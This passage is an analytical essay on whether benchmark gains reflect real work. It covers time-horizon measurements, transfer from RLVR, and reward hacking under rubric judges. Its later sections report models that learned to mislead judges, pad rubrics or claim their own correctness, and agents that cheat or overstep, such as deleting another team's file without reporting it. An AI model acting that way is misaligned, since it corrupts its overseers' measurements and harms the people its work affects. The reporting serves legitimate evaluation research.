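The trend depends on which tasks METR includes, even though all of them are checkable. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the original suite and 131 days on the expanded one. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

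The data is weakest for long tasks. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the others. Measuring human times on long tasks takes a lot of specialists' time. Two attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks, for example, would take 3,200 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on this suite.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) examined how errors in the human completion times affect METR's results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR leaves out people's failed attempts, and accounting for those raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The trend could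 also be biased if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, because the longest tasks would then be harder than their recorded times suggest.

Multiplying human task time by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced METR's straight-line assumption with a flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and some of the early doublings in time horizon took relatively little improvement.

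### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues knew that their tasks were tidier than real work. They listed 16 features that tend to make real tasks harder, such as novel situations, limited resources or real-time coordination with others, and gave each of the longer tasks one point for every feature it had. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, but they thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

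Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But on tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between early 2023 and 2025 in both the messier and cleaner groups.

This is good evidence that agents weren't improving only on tidy tasks, but it covers a narrow range of messiness. A research paper with a messiness score of 12 is 8.8 points above the average task. Extending the line that far would predict a success rate 71 percentage points lower, which is below zero for most of these agents, so the relationship must change somewhere outside the data. And every task in the messier group still had a program to score it.

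### METR's November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

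METR also added tasks from AI research that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

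The two statements are compatible if a proposal could be competent enough to pass but not useful enough for METR to run. On that reading, the grade shows that models are improving, though they still fall short of what the staff need.

Producing no useful evaluations is a worse result if people often succeed at the same task. Professional evaluation designers might also reject many of each other's ideas, just as METR's maintainers rejected some human-written code.

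The usual explanation for the weaker results is that feedback on such work is too slow for reinforcement learning. Researchers may need to use an evaluation for months before they know whether it was worth building, and finding out whether a research direction was a good choice takes even longer. Slow feedback also makes progress hard to track. According to Newsroom America, METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

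### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

Companies that build AI can also study the work their own staff give to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) examined the tasks its researchers delegated. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without anyone having to intervene, up from 23% in March.

The average combines very different results for different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time when checking on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex inference coding, which concerns the software that runs a trained model. Agents usually failed at this coding even though engineers can measure whether the code runs correctly and how fast it is. Checkability may make a skill easier to train, but a checkable task can still be very hard.

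OpenAI had announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". Its earlier report, *Research acceleration* (2026), defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. The September claim and the 46% can both be true, because the claim concerns what agents can do at all, while the 46% measures how often they complete much shorter tasks unaided.

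#### The second selection effect

The 46% success rate applies to tasks that researchers chose to delegate, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also makes clear. Researchers have little reason to give an agent a task they expect it to fail, or one that would take longer to explain than to do. They may also keep tasks for themselves when the results are hard to check. Agents would therefore probably succeed less often across all of the researchers' work.

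Suppose a team has 100 three-hour tasks, and an agent could finish 30 of them. If the team is fairly good at guessing which ones, it might delegate 50 tasks that include 23 of the 30. The agent then succeeds on 46% of the delegated tasks, although it could do only 30% of the full set.

If we assume nothing about how researchers choose which tasks to delegate, a 46% success rate on the 40% they delegated means the overall rate could be anywhere from 18% to 78%. This is the problem of selective labels again, because nobody learns how an agent would have done on a task that a person kept.

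The trend also depends on which tasks researchers delegate. As researchers learn which tasks suit agents, their better choices would raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. But researchers who come to trust agents may give them harder tasks, which would hide real progress. OpenAI's September report noted that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks as well as succeeding more often, so the rise from 23% to 46% may understate how much they improved. Giving agents a random sample of the researchers' tasks would remove both effects, but would waste some time.

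OpenAI's and METR's studies both used real work. People's choices probably made AI look more capable in OpenAI's study, but they made it look less useful in METR's, which tested how much AI speeds up software developers. Developers in METR's study did some tasks with AI and others without it. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), some developers left out tasks they expected AI to speed up, and others declined to take part for the same reason. The true speedup was therefore probably larger than the measured one.

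### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses the internal data to argue that the famous graphs are badly misleading. He blames the limits of tests that a machine can grade, which he says favour well-defined tasks over messy ones. At 80% success, his benchmark-based estimates of the time horizon are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

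A further comparison uses an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Both are much shorter than the many hours METR estimates for such agents, but the two sides of the comparison differ in several ways.

Naam's benchmark-based horizons come from a conversion of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and not from METR's measurements. Naam's 26.7 hours is close to METR's 27, but METR's figure is for 50% success, and the comparison requires Naam's to be for 80%. Horizons at 80% have typically been four or five times shorter than those at 50%, so if Naam's figure is for 80%, the corresponding 50% horizon would be over 100 hours. That is several times what METR measured,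 so the conversion probably exaggerates the gap.

The human times may also differ. METR's come from people who are new to the task, while OpenAI's tasks come from researchers who know the project, and if the times are theirs, they will be shorter for the same work. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on a few issues from METR's own code. The agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher 12 minutes could therefore take an outsider one to three and a half hours, which could account for much of a 33-fold gap.

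#### Why 80% is a sensitive threshold

Some delegated tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as an impossible request or an essential detail the researcher left out. METR removes such tasks from its suite, but a company's records will include them, and they have a large effect on an 80% horizon.

If an agent has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a β of 1, its 80% horizon is 2 hours. If 15% of the tasks are impossible at any length, the agent has to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks. Its 80% horizon then falls to 30 minutes, while its 50% horizon falls only to 5.6 hours. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, the agent could not reach 80% at any length.

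In OpenAI's data, success declines gradually as tasks get longer. It is close to 50% on tasks of two to four hours and reaches 80% only on tasks of around 12 minutes, so the 50% horizon is more than ten times the 80% horizon. One explanation is that some of the tasks are impossible, which Naam lists among critics' objections. Another is that delegated tasks of the same length vary more in difficulty than METR's do, which would also flatten the curve.

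At 50% success, the gap is much smaller. METR's 27 hours is about ten times OpenAI's two or three, although the figures may not describe the same models. A factor of ten is within the range that Kwa and colleagues found between contractors and maintainers, so agents may do about as well on OpenAI's work as METR's tests would predict. But researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and agents would probably do worse on the tasks they kept, which would widen the gap.

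Naam's ratios are therefore a poor measure of how much benchmarks exaggerate ability. The internal figures still matter to anyone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised, because a manager whose vague requests cause a fifth of the failures has to deal with those failures too.

### Paid work outside software

METR and OpenAI both study technical work, while *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares agent benchmarks with the whole American labour market. The researchers collected 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks, sampled the larger ones, and had GPT-5 match each task to fields of work and skills in a government database of 1,016 occupations. Human annotators checked 90 of the tasks and agreed with the matches about 90% of the time.

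Most of the benchmark tasks fell under computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of American jobs. Physical work is an obvious gap, but Wang and colleagues found that some office work was nearly as neglected:

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

Benchmarks show a similar pattern for skills, concentrating on getting information and working with computers. Together, these skills account for less than 5% of employment, weighted by how important each skill is to each job. Benchmarks largely omit dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

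Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to builders favouring fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to verify. That is plausible, but the counts alone can't establish it, because other factors could also contribute. Benchmark builders are usually programmers, software projects publish their work for free, and AI companies want to automate their own engineering. Law firms keep most of their documents confidential, which would keep legal work out of benchmarks even if it were easy to grade.

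A manager applying the bias formula would find that benchmarks leave out a very large share of the work and provide almost no evidence about how differently models do on it.

#### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two benchmarks from October 2025 use human judges, which lets them cover a wider range of paid work. *GDPval* (2025) had professionals compare an AI system's work with an expert's without knowing which was which. The published comparisons use a subset of 220 tasks. No other benchmark in Wang and colleagues' collection covers a wider range of skills than GDPval. In one task, an accountant has to prepare a profit-and-loss statement for a music tour.

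The professionals rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of cases. They could sometimes guess which model had produced a piece of work, because some models had recognisable styles, such as the frequent dashes in OpenAI's. Claude did especially well on appearance, including document formatting, which matters to clients but doesn't show that the numbers in a document are right.

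Expert comparisons are expensive, so some researchers have replaced the experts with AI models. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reused GDPval's tasks with a small Gemini model as the judge. In a consistency check of that judge and two other models, any two of them gave the same verdict 72% to 77% of the time.

GDPval does not need an answer key, but it still removes some of the ambiguity of real work. The AI system receives a written task with the source files attached, so somebody has already decided what the client needs and which documents matter. An accountant at work might first have to find out which of three spreadsheets is current.

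In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on complete freelance projects. People judged whether an agent's work was at least as good as the original freelancer's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

Both benchmarks rely on human judgment, so the difference between 47.6% and 2.5% can't be due to checkability alone. Whole projects are longer, and a single broken file can make the result unusable. Both results are over a year old, and models have improved too much since then for either to be a good estimate of what they can do now.

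### A delay or a limit

The gap between benchmarks and real work might be only a delay. If agents' time horizons on both double at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant, and so does the delay. Naam's ratio of 33 is about five doublings, which take 18 months at METR's current pace. Even if that ratio is right, agents could do on real work in mid-2028 what they did on benchmarks in late 2026.

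Several results support this view. Success on METR's messier tasks rose as fast as on its cleaner ones. In other fields, METR found very different horizons but similar exponential growth. OpenAI's researchers saw success on tasks of two to four hours double in about eight months. On a curve with a β of 1, going from 23% to 46% at a fixed length requires the horizon to almost triple, which over eight months means doubling roughly every five months. A flatter curve would imply faster growth.

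Naam argues that the gap is widening because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. If that continued, the lag would keep growing. But those months cover little more than one doubling at METR's pace, and a change in what researchers delegated could have slowed the growth.

Most of the evidence for rapid growth comes from work that a program can score, which is a stronger reason for doubt. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that harder-to-verify tasks may not have sped up as much. METR's messier tasks also had automated graders. The evaluation-design task had no automated grader, and the models' rise to "borderline above the bar" within a year shows that they can improve without one. But two grades a year apart are too few to show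 whether the models will go on to design evaluations that METR's staff would use.

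## Whether skill trained on checkable tasks carries over

Training and testing both need a grader, so developers train models on many of the same kinds of task that evaluators use to test them. A high score on checkable tasks might therefore reflect either general skill or only practice at that kind of task.

Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, describe reinforcement-learning environments, where models practise graded tasks, as central to how the leading companies train their models. They cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on these environments within a year. Benchmarks may influence which environments developers choose. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that people "take inspiration from the evals" because they want good scores when a model comes out. He suggested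 that this, combined with poor generalisation, could explain why models do better on tests than in practical use, but he offered no measurements.

The effect on a benchmark depends on how much of the improvement carries over. Let t be a model's gain on uncheckable tasks divided by its gain on checkable ones, and p the share of tasks that testers can check. A round of training then changes the benchmark's bias by

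change in bias = (1 − p) × gain on checkable tasks × (1 − t)

If all of the gain on checkable tasks carries over to the other tasks (t = 1), the bias stays the same. Suppose instead that 40% of tasks are checkable (p = 0.4), the gain on them is 0.30, and a third of that gain carries over. The bias then grows by 0.12.

### One RLVR update

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe a widely used algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a grader gives each one a reward, such as 1 for a match with the key and 0 otherwise. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

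advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The algorithm then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so, with a limit on how much one update can change the model. Every word of an answer gets the same advantage, so a lucky guess also reinforces the faulty reasoning that led to it. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

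When a user asks for advice about whether to start a project, the model can write eight answers, but no program can determine which deserve a reward, so the formula has no input. The developer then has the same options as a benchmark builder, who can select checkable tasks, narrow the grading criterion or remove the ambiguity.

### Experiments on transfer

One hypothesis is that graded practice builds general skill. A model that learns to check its steps and abandon a failing approach in mathematics could do the same when it gives advice. Barber and Denain quote Karpathy's view that models trained on many verifiable tasks spontaneously develop strategies that look like reasoning. Another hypothesis is that models improve mainly at what the graders reward. t should be close to 1 under the first hypothesis and close to 0 under the second, or negative if the training damages other skills.

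An early test came from Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with no previous tuning for conversation, on mathematics problems alone. One copy learned by reinforcement, with the correct answer as its only guide. Another learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model. These are their average scores on three groups of four tests:

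| Tests | Before training | After reinforcement | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science and coding | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

Reinforcement learning improved performance in all three groups, while imitation sharply reduced it in the third. Huan and colleagues saw a similar contrast among more than 20 released models, so the training method seems to affect transfer as much as the subject does.

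The evidence for transfer to tasks that need little reasoning is weaker than the averages make it look, because most of the gain comes from one test. Huan and colleagues divide the average relative gain on those tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics, which gives an index of 29%. Without the one test, which asks questions about a passage and on which the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, the index would be about 5%. All the tests of these tasks also have answer keys, so even a high index would show transfer only between kinds of checkable work.

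Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 released models with the versions they were trained from. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the fields the training covered and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. Results varied widely, and six models improved outside their training fields. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.3 on questions about subjects such as law, finance and medicine.

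Developers had trained those models in many different ways, so Hu and colleagues also ran their own experiment. They trained three copies of a small model, one on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-based subjects, using 40,000 problems for each. Overall, no copy improved significantly outside its own field. The copy trained on knowledge questions got better at mathematics and worse at knowledge questions, which neither hypothesis predicts.

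The choice of starting model may explain part of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues' small model had already learned from a stronger reasoning model, so it may have had less general skill left to gain. When they repeated the mathematics training with a different model, its accuracy outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points, while the first model's had fallen by 1.8.

#### Better answers or better formatting

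*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) found that some apparent transfer comes from how answers are graded. Automated graders often look for the final answer inside a box, a format common in mathematics. In one example, the original model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained model put the letter B in a box. Both were right, but a grader that checks only boxed answers would credit only the trained model.

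Lyu compared four pairs of models with about seven billion parameters, before and after RLVR. Using graders copied from public code, Lyu measured an average gain of 22.5 points on multiple-choice questions outside the training field. Rescoring the same outputs with a grader that also recognised answers stated in the text reduced the gain to 4.0 points. Over four-fifths of the original gain therefore came from formatting. A separate estimate, made by having language models read the responses, was 77%.

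Lyu wrote the prompts and chose to use some of these graders on these tests, so the 82% does not apply directly to published results. On one larger pair, trained with a different method, almost none of the gain came from formatting. Still, improvements from very low starting scores, such as Huan and colleagues' 10.0, need this check before they are interpreted as transfer.

#### From mathematics to conversation

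Tests with answer keys can't show whether skill carries over to open-ended work. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) included two tests of open-ended conversation, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which a model judge compares each response with another model's. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm on 5,000 prompts each, and varied the prompts and the reward separately. The reward came from either an answer checker or a reward model trained to predict which responses people prefer.

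| Training prompts | Reward | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Coding (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects | Answer checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
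| Open-ended chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

RLVR on mathematics alone produced 45% of the AlpacaEval gain that chat training produced and 71% of the Arena-Hard gain, which is substantial transfer from problems with one right answer to conversation. But another group's model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval, so more training of this kind may not close the gap with chat training. Scores from chat training were still rising as Yin and colleagues added prompts.

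Transfer in the other direction was stronger. Chat training, which never used an answer key, improved mathematics and coding almost as much as mathematics training did. A reward model may score correct answers higher because people prefer them. It is also possible that many kinds of reinforcement bring out skills the model already has, in which case a gain in mathematics is weak evidence of what the mathematics problems taught it.

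Some of the gain in conversation could come from an untuned model learning to give complete replies, but probably not all of it, since a copy trained to imitate 5,000 conversations scored only 2.6 on AlpacaEval. A more serious weakness is that no people judged the responses. The reward model and the judge may reward the same traits, which would give chat training an advantage. When Yin and colleagues switched to a Gemini judge, the AlpacaEval scores fell to 8.9 for mathematics training and 21.9 for chat training. Chat training still led, but its lead shrank from 31 points to 13.

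### Training on work without an answer key

If transfer is only partial, developers can try to train on open-ended tasks directly. They can use a reward model, or give a model judge a rubric for each task and use the judge's score as the reward.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model to write research plans. Like advice about starting a project, research plans are slow and expensive to test. A language model extracted a research goal from each of a set of published papers, along with a rubric of ten things a good plan should include. A second model, Qwen3-30B, wrote plans without access to the rubrics, and a frozen copy of it used the rubrics to grade them. Plans over 750 words received a penalty because longer plans tend to satisfy more criteria.

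The researchers then had people evaluate the trained model, using human judgments that had played no part in its training. Twenty-five machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans the model wrote before and after training. The plans covered 100 new goals, and three experts compared the plans for each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and the average rating rose from 7.3 before training to 7.9 out of 10 after it.

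| Question put to the experts | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the stated requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which proposes a more thorough investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with fewer unnecessary steps? | 36.4% |

This is good evidence that training can improve open-ended work without an answer key. But the experts only read the plans, and nobody carried them out. The low marks for feasibility also matter, because an over-complicated plan may fail in ways a reader can't foresee.

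The grader had missed this fault. As training went on, it rated the plans as more economical, while a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated them as less economical. From about step 120, their ratings of overall quality also diverged, so Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100. Without the second grader, they might have kept training and ended up with worse plans.

### When models learn to please the judge

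*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks a judge's score into three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

A small bias in the judge may do little harm in a test if it affects all models equally. It can do more harm in training, where a model writes thousands of answers and the algorithm reinforces whatever scores well, so anything the judge overrates becomes more common. This effect builds up over many updates, whereas the judge's random errors tend to average out.

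Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in medicine and science. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to mark as satisfied and calculated what share a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share in medicine rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A typical error was to give full credit when a response only partly met a criterion, such as by including one of two required elements.

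A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. Even with that judge, the panel preferred the trained model when it used the rubrics, while judges without rubrics preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The judge applied the rubrics more or less correctly, but the rubrics omitted things that matter.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies another cause: most rubrics add up points. Suppose a medical rubric has 30 equally weighted criteria, one of which is to send the patient to hospital. An answer that omits this but includes three easy reminders, such as to drink water, scores two points more than an answer that does the reverse. When the researchers edited answers from an untrained model, naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation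 lowered it by only 0.9.

Training a small model on such rubrics raised its score for covering the rubric's criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria written by doctors, which test whether an answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to the message "My baby has a fever", the model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text. Length alone did not explain the decline, since cutting answers by 42% left the score on the doctors' criteria unchanged.

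As a remedy, the researchers grouped related criteria and gave credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group and avoided a specified serious failure. This raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. The untrained model still scored higher on the doctors' criteria, partly because it gave cautious answers that left out much of what the rubrics required. A model applied the doctors' criteria, so the study doesn't show how doctors would have rated the answers.

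In writing, by contrast, two model judges that saw no rubric almost always preferred the trained model. That could be real improvement, but Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show why people need to check such preferences. They trained a small Llama model using judges that reason before scoring. The model then won about 90% of its comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, ranking above much stronger models such as Gemini 2.5. When the researchers read its outputs, they found that it had learned to mislead judges instead of writing well. The same method also misled judges that had not been used in its training.

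Other studies report subtler versions of the problem. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that a total rubric score can rise while some aspects of quality decline. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), models gained credit by stating that their answers were correct, and scores fell when a judge regraded the answers after being told to ignore such claims. At one stage of that training, all eight answers to a prompt received full marks in 41% of cases, so their scores could no longer be used to rank them.

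Researchers are trying to improve both the rubrics and the training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random at each step so that a model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tries to learn a reward that recognises expert writing. But developers who train with model judges recreate the overlap between training and testing, so a benchmark that uses a similar judge may reward the same mistakes that training did.

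### A test that could separate the hypotheses

The scores of released models can't settle whether RLVR builds general skill, because companies often combine it with training on human preferences. A fair test would start with a model that already converses well, so that learning to give complete replies couldn't explain any gain. Researchers would train one copy with RLVR on mathematics and code, leave another unchanged, and ask experts to compare the two copies' advice or research plans without knowing which copy wrote which. The answers would need to be similar in length and format.

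Transfer would be the best explanation if experts clearly preferred the trained copy and the preference grew as training continued. If the trained copy improved greatly at mathematics but experts still preferred it only half the time, that would be strong evidence against transfer for that model and kind of work. In a study the size of Goel and colleagues', with 300 judgments, an observed preference of 50% would make a true rate above about 56% unlikely.

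Experts can also be wrong about which plan is better. A stricter test would have researchers carry out a random sample of plans from both copies and compare the results. If the trained copy's plans led to better research, it would be much harder to argue that the copy had only learned to please a judge.

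## Safety and alignment tests with and without a right answer

Transfer experiments test whether a model's skill at checkable tasks extends to other work. Safety testers want to know whether a model is aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its developers and users intend. They can observe this directly only in some situations, so they have to ask whether the model's conduct there extends to others.

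If someone asks for instructions to make nerve gas, anyone can read the reply and see whether the model refused. Now suppose someone asks for an opinion on a business plan they have worked on for years, and the model replies warmly and mentions two small risks. A tester would have to know how good the plan is to tell whether the reply is flattery or a fair assessment.

### Which safety questions have checkable answers

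A safety question can be hard to check because people disagree about the right behaviour, or because they agree but can't find out what the model did.

| Question about the model | Do people agree on the right behaviour? | How a tester can find out what it did |
|---|---|---|
| Does it refuse plainly harmful requests? | Yes | Read the reply |
| Does it avoid cheating on a test? | Yes, if the rules are explicit | Search a log of its actions |
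| Does it overstate its results? | Yes | Inspect or redo the work |
| Does it take care in work nobody can fully check? | Yes | Often impossible |
| Does it flatter people who want advice? | Mostly | Assess the user's idea independently |
| Does it weigh conflicting principles well? | Often not | Read the reply and debate it |

Even cheating can be hard to find in a long log. Meta's HackBench, which 杨 (2026) describes in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, contains 169 records of AI research agents at work. A record has 264 commands on average, and typically only one of them is a cheat. Models had to identify the exact commands. Their grade, called F1, combines the share of flagged commands that were really cheats (precision) with the share of cheats that the model flagged (recall):

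F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100, and most models scored below 53. Researchers had inserted 128 of the cheats artificially, so the scores may not carry over exactly to cheats that occur naturally. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids the search for cheats by planting shortcuts in command-line tasks, so a program can detect when an agent takes one. The resulting count is reliable only for the planted shortcuts.

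### Why unclear cases might matter more

Reviewers are more likely to miss mistakes in uncheckable work. Suppose a model makes serious mistakes in 10% of its checkable tasks and reviewers catch 95% of them, leaving mistakes in 0.5% of those tasks. If the model makes serious mistakes in only 5% of its uncheckable tasks, but reviewers catch 10% of them, mistakes remain in 4.5%. The difference will probably grow, because developers can train a model to avoid the mistakes they catch.

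Ryan Greenblatt applies this concern to safety research in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026. He expects people will eventually have to hand nearly all of this research to AI systems. Much of it is open-ended and conceptually confusing, and he thinks current models behave worst on that kind of work.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* places the difficulty further in the future. When a person can read a record of a model's actions and see whether something is wrong, developers have a ground truth and can keep correcting the model until the fault is gone. They lose that ground truth once a system's work becomes too complex for its overseers to understand, but the essay argues that current models have not really reached that point. Both accounts could be right, since a busy reviewer can miss a fault they would understand if they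 found it.

The opposing view is that clear violations reveal a model's character. Cawley (2026) quotes a version of it in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. On this view, a model that cheats when the rules are plain is unlikely to be scrupulous when they are vague, so a test of cheating measures something that matters in every setting. Clear violations are also easier to act on. A buyer can compare cheating rates between models, and a developer who finds cheating can trace it to the training task that rewarded it.

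The claim about character rests on an analogy with people, since people who are dishonest in small matters are often dishonest in large ones. Greenblatt uses the same analogy when he writes that a colleague who behaved like these models would seem pathologically dishonest, but he warns that traits that occur together in people need not occur together in AI systems. If the analogy holds, models that do well on clear tests should also do well in unclear situations.

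### A checkable measure of cheating

Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, opened its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that each agent faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments and attempts every variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

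An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in a build cache, a shared store of files that programmers' tools reuse. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
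|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The large differences are convincing, but the small ones may be due to chance, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average over scenarios can also hide different patterns. A model could reach 60% by always cheating in 15 of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, which would suggest particular weaknesses, or by cheating 60% of the time in every scenario, which would suggest a general habit.

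The scores are meaningful only if the scenarios were clear. A program can confirm that a file is gone, but someone had to decide beforehand that deleting it was wrong. In a real office, an agent might be unable to tell whether another team still needed the file. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from judging how obvious the boundaries were.

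Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. The company also sells tests to the developers it ranks. On its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it offers developers benchmarks for measuring risk before a release. Even if the public scoring is fair, a customer could therefore have had more practice than other developers at removing the faults that such tests detect.

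The tracker also provides weak evidence against the view that cheating reveals a model's general character. Google's newest Gemini models cheated more often than the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but they were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The evidence is weak because resisting an attacker is partly a skill.

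#### How much the rules change behaviour

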